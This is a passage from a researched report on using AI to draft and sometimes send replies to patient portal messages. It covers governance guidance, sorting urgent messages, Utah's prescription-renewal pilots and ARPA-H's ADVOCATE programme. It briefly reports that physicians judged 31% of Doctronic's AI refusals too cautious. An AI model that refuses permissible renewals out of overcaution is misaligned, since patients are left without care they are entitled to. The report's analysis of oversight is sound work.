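A hospital can pause AI drafting more easily than most of its software because clinicians can immediately go back to writing their own replies. Pausing would be harder if the hospital had cut staff on the assumption that drafts would save time. A hospital that uses its EHR vendor's tool should check in advance that its own staff can switch it off.

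Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, recommends clear ownership and accountability for an AI tool's risks throughout its life (2026). For drafting, the owner would need to read the monitoring results and have time to act on them.

### Published guidance

In the US, the most prominent guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It recommends testing tools on local data, monitoring them according to risk, reporting safety events confidentially to an independent body, and rechecking performance after updates. It doesn't specify how many outputs a hospital should test or what error rate is acceptable.

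Under this guidance, hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools for administration or documentation. A drafting tool can serve any of these purposes, so a hospital that classes it as documentation might check it too rarely. It would be safer to set the schedule by message type and check messages about symptoms and medication most often.

CHAI's risk-rating tool rates human oversight as low-risk if a relevant expert always reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Drafting would get this low rating under most hospitals' rules, even if reviewers missed two-thirds of the errors. Another part of the tool partly offsets this by giving a high risk rating to systems that health professionals use as part of their clinical judgement. Hospitals could make the oversight rating more useful by basing it on the measured share of errors their reviewers miss.

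CHAI (2026) released governance playbooks in May, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. The certification covers an organisation's safeguards and does not validate individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first to earn it (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). A certificate may show that a hospital has a monitoring process, but it isn't evidence that the hospital's drafts are safe.

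CHAI also publishes testing frameworks for particular uses. In December 2025, it added four, for health-advice chatbots, insurance approvals, record retrieval and clinical decision support (CHAI, 2025). None covers drafted replies, although a hospital could borrow from the last two.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers software that can also write letters. It tells organisations to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, identify hazards such as missing information, and complete the work required by DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations introducing health software. The May 2026 version of NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says staff must check notes and letters and are responsible for their accuracy.

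The MHRA has also clarified its position since NHS England's 2025 advice on whether scribes are medical devices. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, some voice products intended only to transcribe and summarise consultations, suggest clinical codes or draft correspondence for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Hospitals using those products can't rely on device regulation to check their safety, so their own testing matters more. The new position is about voice products, and a tool that answers patients' clinical questions could still be a device.

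Hospitals may not follow a standard even when one exists. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cites research finding that three out of four digital tools that influence patient care in a typical NHS trust could not be shown to meet minimum legal or clinical safety requirements.

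## Could some messages be sent without a clinician reading them?

Hospitals could probably let software answer a narrow group of messages by itself, such as questions about appointment times. First they would need to show that the software almost never mistakes an urgent message for a routine one. The largest recent test, at Mass General Brigham in Boston, is encouraging but too small to show this.

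### The case for it

Clinician review takes time and misses many errors, and it probably helps least with routine messages. Suppose that one in 1,000 drafts about appointments contains a serious error, and that clinicians spend 30 seconds on each draft and catch a third of the errors. They would have to review 3,000 drafts, which would take 25 hours, to catch one error. If one in 50 drafts about new symptoms contains a serious error, they would catch one in every 150 drafts, or every 75 minutes. I made up these error rates, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction. A hospital that stopped reviewing appointment drafts could use the 25 hours to review symptom drafts more slowly and telephone more patients.

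Routine messages also take up a lot of time. In the study that Xi summarised, physicians spent more time in total on edits about scheduling than on edits about clinical interpretation. Patients would benefit too, since someone who asks on Saturday night whether the clinic opens on Monday could have the answer in seconds.

Clinicians already don't read some of these messages, so for those the change would be smaller than it sounds. Emory sends administrative messages to a separate queue. Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente uses AI to redirect 'simple' patient messages from physician inboxes* describes a tool, built without GPT-4, that diverted questions about pharmacy hours and refills from physicians.

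### The case against it

Timothy Burdick, the family physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, argued in Today's Hospitalist that a clinician will always have to edit a reply before it goes to the patient. He expects better models to make review faster and less tiring, but not to replace it.

The Dartmouth study supports Burdick on clinical questions, since the drafts rarely asked about symptoms and one gave dietary advice to a woman who might have been pregnant. It supports much less strongly keeping clinicians involved in questions about opening hours, which have one right answer that software can look up.

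A better objection is that nobody knows a message is routine until someone has read it. A patient might write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? I've been too dizzy to drive." Software could move the appointment and send an accurate confirmation, but no one would know about the dizziness. A reviewer who checks the draft also reads the patient's message and can decide to call. A hospital that measured only the accuracy of its drafts would miss this benefit of review.

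Reviewers also notice when something is wrong with the tool. If the prompt contains an outdated clinic rule, a nurse will probably spot it after a few drafts. Without a reviewer, the same wrong answer could reach hundreds of patients before one of them complains.

### What an error would cost

How serious an error could be matters, and so does whether the patient would notice it in time. The table gives my rough judgement for five kinds of message.

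| Message | What a wrong reply could do | Could software reply unread? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments and billing | Cause a missed visit or a wrong payment, which the patient can usually put right | Yes, if it takes the answer from the booking or billing system |
| Refill status | Leave the patient without tablets for a few days | Yes, for reporting the status of an order but not for approving one |
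| Normal test results | Reassure someone who needs treatment | Perhaps, with fixed wording and a strict definition of "normal" |
| New symptoms | Delay emergency care | No |
| Medication changes | Cause injury before anyone notices | No |

Even the safest row has exceptions. A wrong date matters much more for chemotherapy than for a routine check-up, so a hospital might exclude some clinics altogether. In the second row, a patient who asks about a refill may already have run out of insulin or a blood thinner, which makes the request a clinical problem.

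Normal results are the hardest to classify. A laboratory's normal range applies to people in general, so a value within it can still be a warning sign in a particular patient. A PSA of 1 is unremarkable in most men, but it can mean that cancer has returned in a man whose prostate has been removed. He would have no reason to question a message saying that the result was normal. Automation is still appealing because there are so many normal results and the replies are nearly identical. Software could handle some of the exceptions with rules, for example by sending a result to a clinician if the patient has had cancer or if the value has changed a lot since the last test.

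A normal result may also leave the patient's problem unexplained. Someone with months of fatigue and a normal blood count still needs to know what happens next, and a cheerful automatic message could lead them to stop seeking help.

### Finding the urgent messages

Any system that sends replies no clinician has read depends on a sorter, the software that decides which messages a person must see. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) describes Mass General Brigham's test of six models on 1,303 portal messages. GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. One model that ran on the hospital's own computers matched the cloud models, which matters for hospitals that don't want to send messages to an outside company or have their sorter change without warning.

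GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages, but by the 3/n rule from the previous section, its true miss rate could be as high as 3/134, or about 2.2%. About a tenth of the test messages were urgent. If the same were true of Emory's 16,500 messages a day, a 2.2% miss rate would mean about 37 missed urgent messages a day. If only 1% were urgent, it would mean about four. GPT-5's true miss rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss. If one message in ten is urgent, clinicians would have to label about 30,000 messages to find that many.

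Defenders of automation could reasonably reply that even 2.2% is much lower than the two-thirds of planted errors that physicians missed in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. But those physicians were reading messages alongside faulty drafts, which may have misled them. A fair comparison would give the same messages, without drafts, to the sorter and to the staff who normally read them.

A sorter that flagged every message as urgent would miss no urgent ones, so hospitals also need to know how many routine messages a sorter flags. One that flags half of them may still be safe, but it saves much less time.

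Hospitals also need to know who decided which messages were urgent. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models judge the urgency of portal messages, cites research on how physicians and nurses differ in what they consider urgent. If two clinicians would disagree about a message, a sorter that agrees with one can still miss what worried the other.

The benchmark tests whether models can tell which of two messages is more urgent. That is useful for sorting an inbox, but a hospital that sends replies without a clinician reading them has to judge each message on its own. A ranking isn't enough for this, because all the messages in an inbox may be harmless, or all may be serious.

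Software that sorts patient messages can be useful for ordering the inbox long before it is good enough to support sending replies that no clinician has read. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a tool at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group that sorted messages with 81% accuracy and sped up replies by nearly 17 hours. 2 Minute Medicine's *Natural language processing NLP model sped up patient message management* describes another, which its developers trained on 40,000 messages and then used at four outpatient sites to route messages as urgent, clinician, refill, schedule or form. When either tool misses an urgent message, staff still read it later, whereas a message answered without a clinician's review may leave the queue for good.

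Results also vary between models. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a small model trained for the task judged urgency correctly in 81% of invented portal messages. A Qwen model given only an instruction scored 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A hospital can't assume that its own model will sort messages as well as GPT-5 did in Boston.

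A sorter that looks for messages that are certainly routine would be safer than one that looks for urgent messages. The software would send a reply that no clinician had read only if the patient's message contained an appointment question and nothing else. Any mention of a symptom, a medicine or distress would send the message to a person, as would an attachment or a sentence that the sorter couldn't classify. The dizzy patient's message would then reach a nurse even if the sorter didn't recognise dizziness as urgent.

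### The other requirements

The hospital would also have to show that its replies in each category are almost always right. Evidence about billing replies wouldn't justify sending refill replies unread, so each category needs its own silent test, of about 3,000 replies by the same rule. After a change of model or prompt, clinicians would have to go back to reviewing every reply until the new version passed.

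Patients also need a quick route to a person. California already requires unreviewed AI messages about a patient's health to include an AI notice and instructions for reaching a person. A phone number is not enough if nobody answers it at night. If the patient writes back, their second message should go straight to staff, since the first reply probably didn't give them the answer they needed.

Finally, someone has to be accountable for each category. They would read a random sample of the replies after they are sent, but sampling is a poor substitute for review. If they read 10% of the replies, each dangerous one has a 90% chance of going unread. Sampling can show that the error rate has risen, but by then some patients will already have acted on the errors.

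This person should also approve any new category. Each small extension, from opening hours to refill status to normal results, will look reasonable and save money, so a hospital could end up automating replies about symptoms without anyone having decided to.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Companies and regulators are already testing software with less human review, and some of the best-known trials involve medication rather than parking or billing. Epic's Ask Emmie answers health questions without a clinician reading the answers, but its users know they are asking an assistant, whereas someone who writes to their clinic expects a person to read the message.

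In Utah, Doctronic is testing the AI prescription-renewal system mentioned earlier. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The system can renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list includes psychiatric medications and birth control but no injections. It can't prescribe new drugs, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, which was still under way in August 2026, a licensed practitioner authorises every request. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it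 will check a random sample.

In May, Doctronic published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the AI's recommendations to renew. So in about two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician approved on the information it had gathered. Physicians also thought that 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious.

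The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise it but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and seeing the AI's recommendation may have influenced them. Utah's AI office has started an independent review. Doctronic has said it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and if it does, the results from the more cautious version will no longer apply.

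About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Disagreements between the AI and the clinicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. These results are reassuring about the AI's recommendations, but a practitioner was still authorising every request, so they can't show how safe the system would be without that approval.

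In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the system only after launch. The AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing EHR. A hospital that automated refills would already have that record, which would help if the medication list is up to date.

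Utah has continued its experiment. By October, Legion, Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### ADVOCATE

The most ambitious US project is ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal funder of high-risk medical research. It aims to produce the first AI agent with FDA authorisation to care for patients with heart disease around the clock. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agent would adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise by itself and bring in clinicians when necessary.

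ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026, with up to $62.7 million in funding over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build an agent for patients with heart failure. Stanford will build a separate AI to supervise the agents, and Duke and Kaiser Permanente will test them in health systems. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

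Medication changes are in the riskiest group of the table above. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, said that one wrong medication adjustment in heart failure can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*). Atman therefore uses an LLM only to read records and talk to patients. A separate program with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions and records the logic and evidence behind each one. Updoc's agent will also check every proposed action against clinician-approved protocols.

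Hospitals could divide the work the same way for simple messages. The booking system would supply the date, a fixed rule would decide whether software may send it, and the LLM would only put the date into a sentence. This would prevent most fabrications, but the LLM could still misunderstand the patient, who would then receive accurate information that doesn't answer their question.

Stanford's supervising AI will filter out unusual cases, apply fixed rules and then have another agent investigate and give reasons for each claim it checks. That is more thorough than the checker described earlier, which missed over 40% of the errors a physician had marked in Stanford's drafts. The supervising AI could still miss the same things as the agents it supervises, particularly if both rely on the same incomplete record.

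ADVOCATE has no safety results yet. Atman plans a silent test of its agent at one center, and Kaiser Permanente plans silent testing and randomised trials. The teams building the agents must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their awards, which means by about September 2028.
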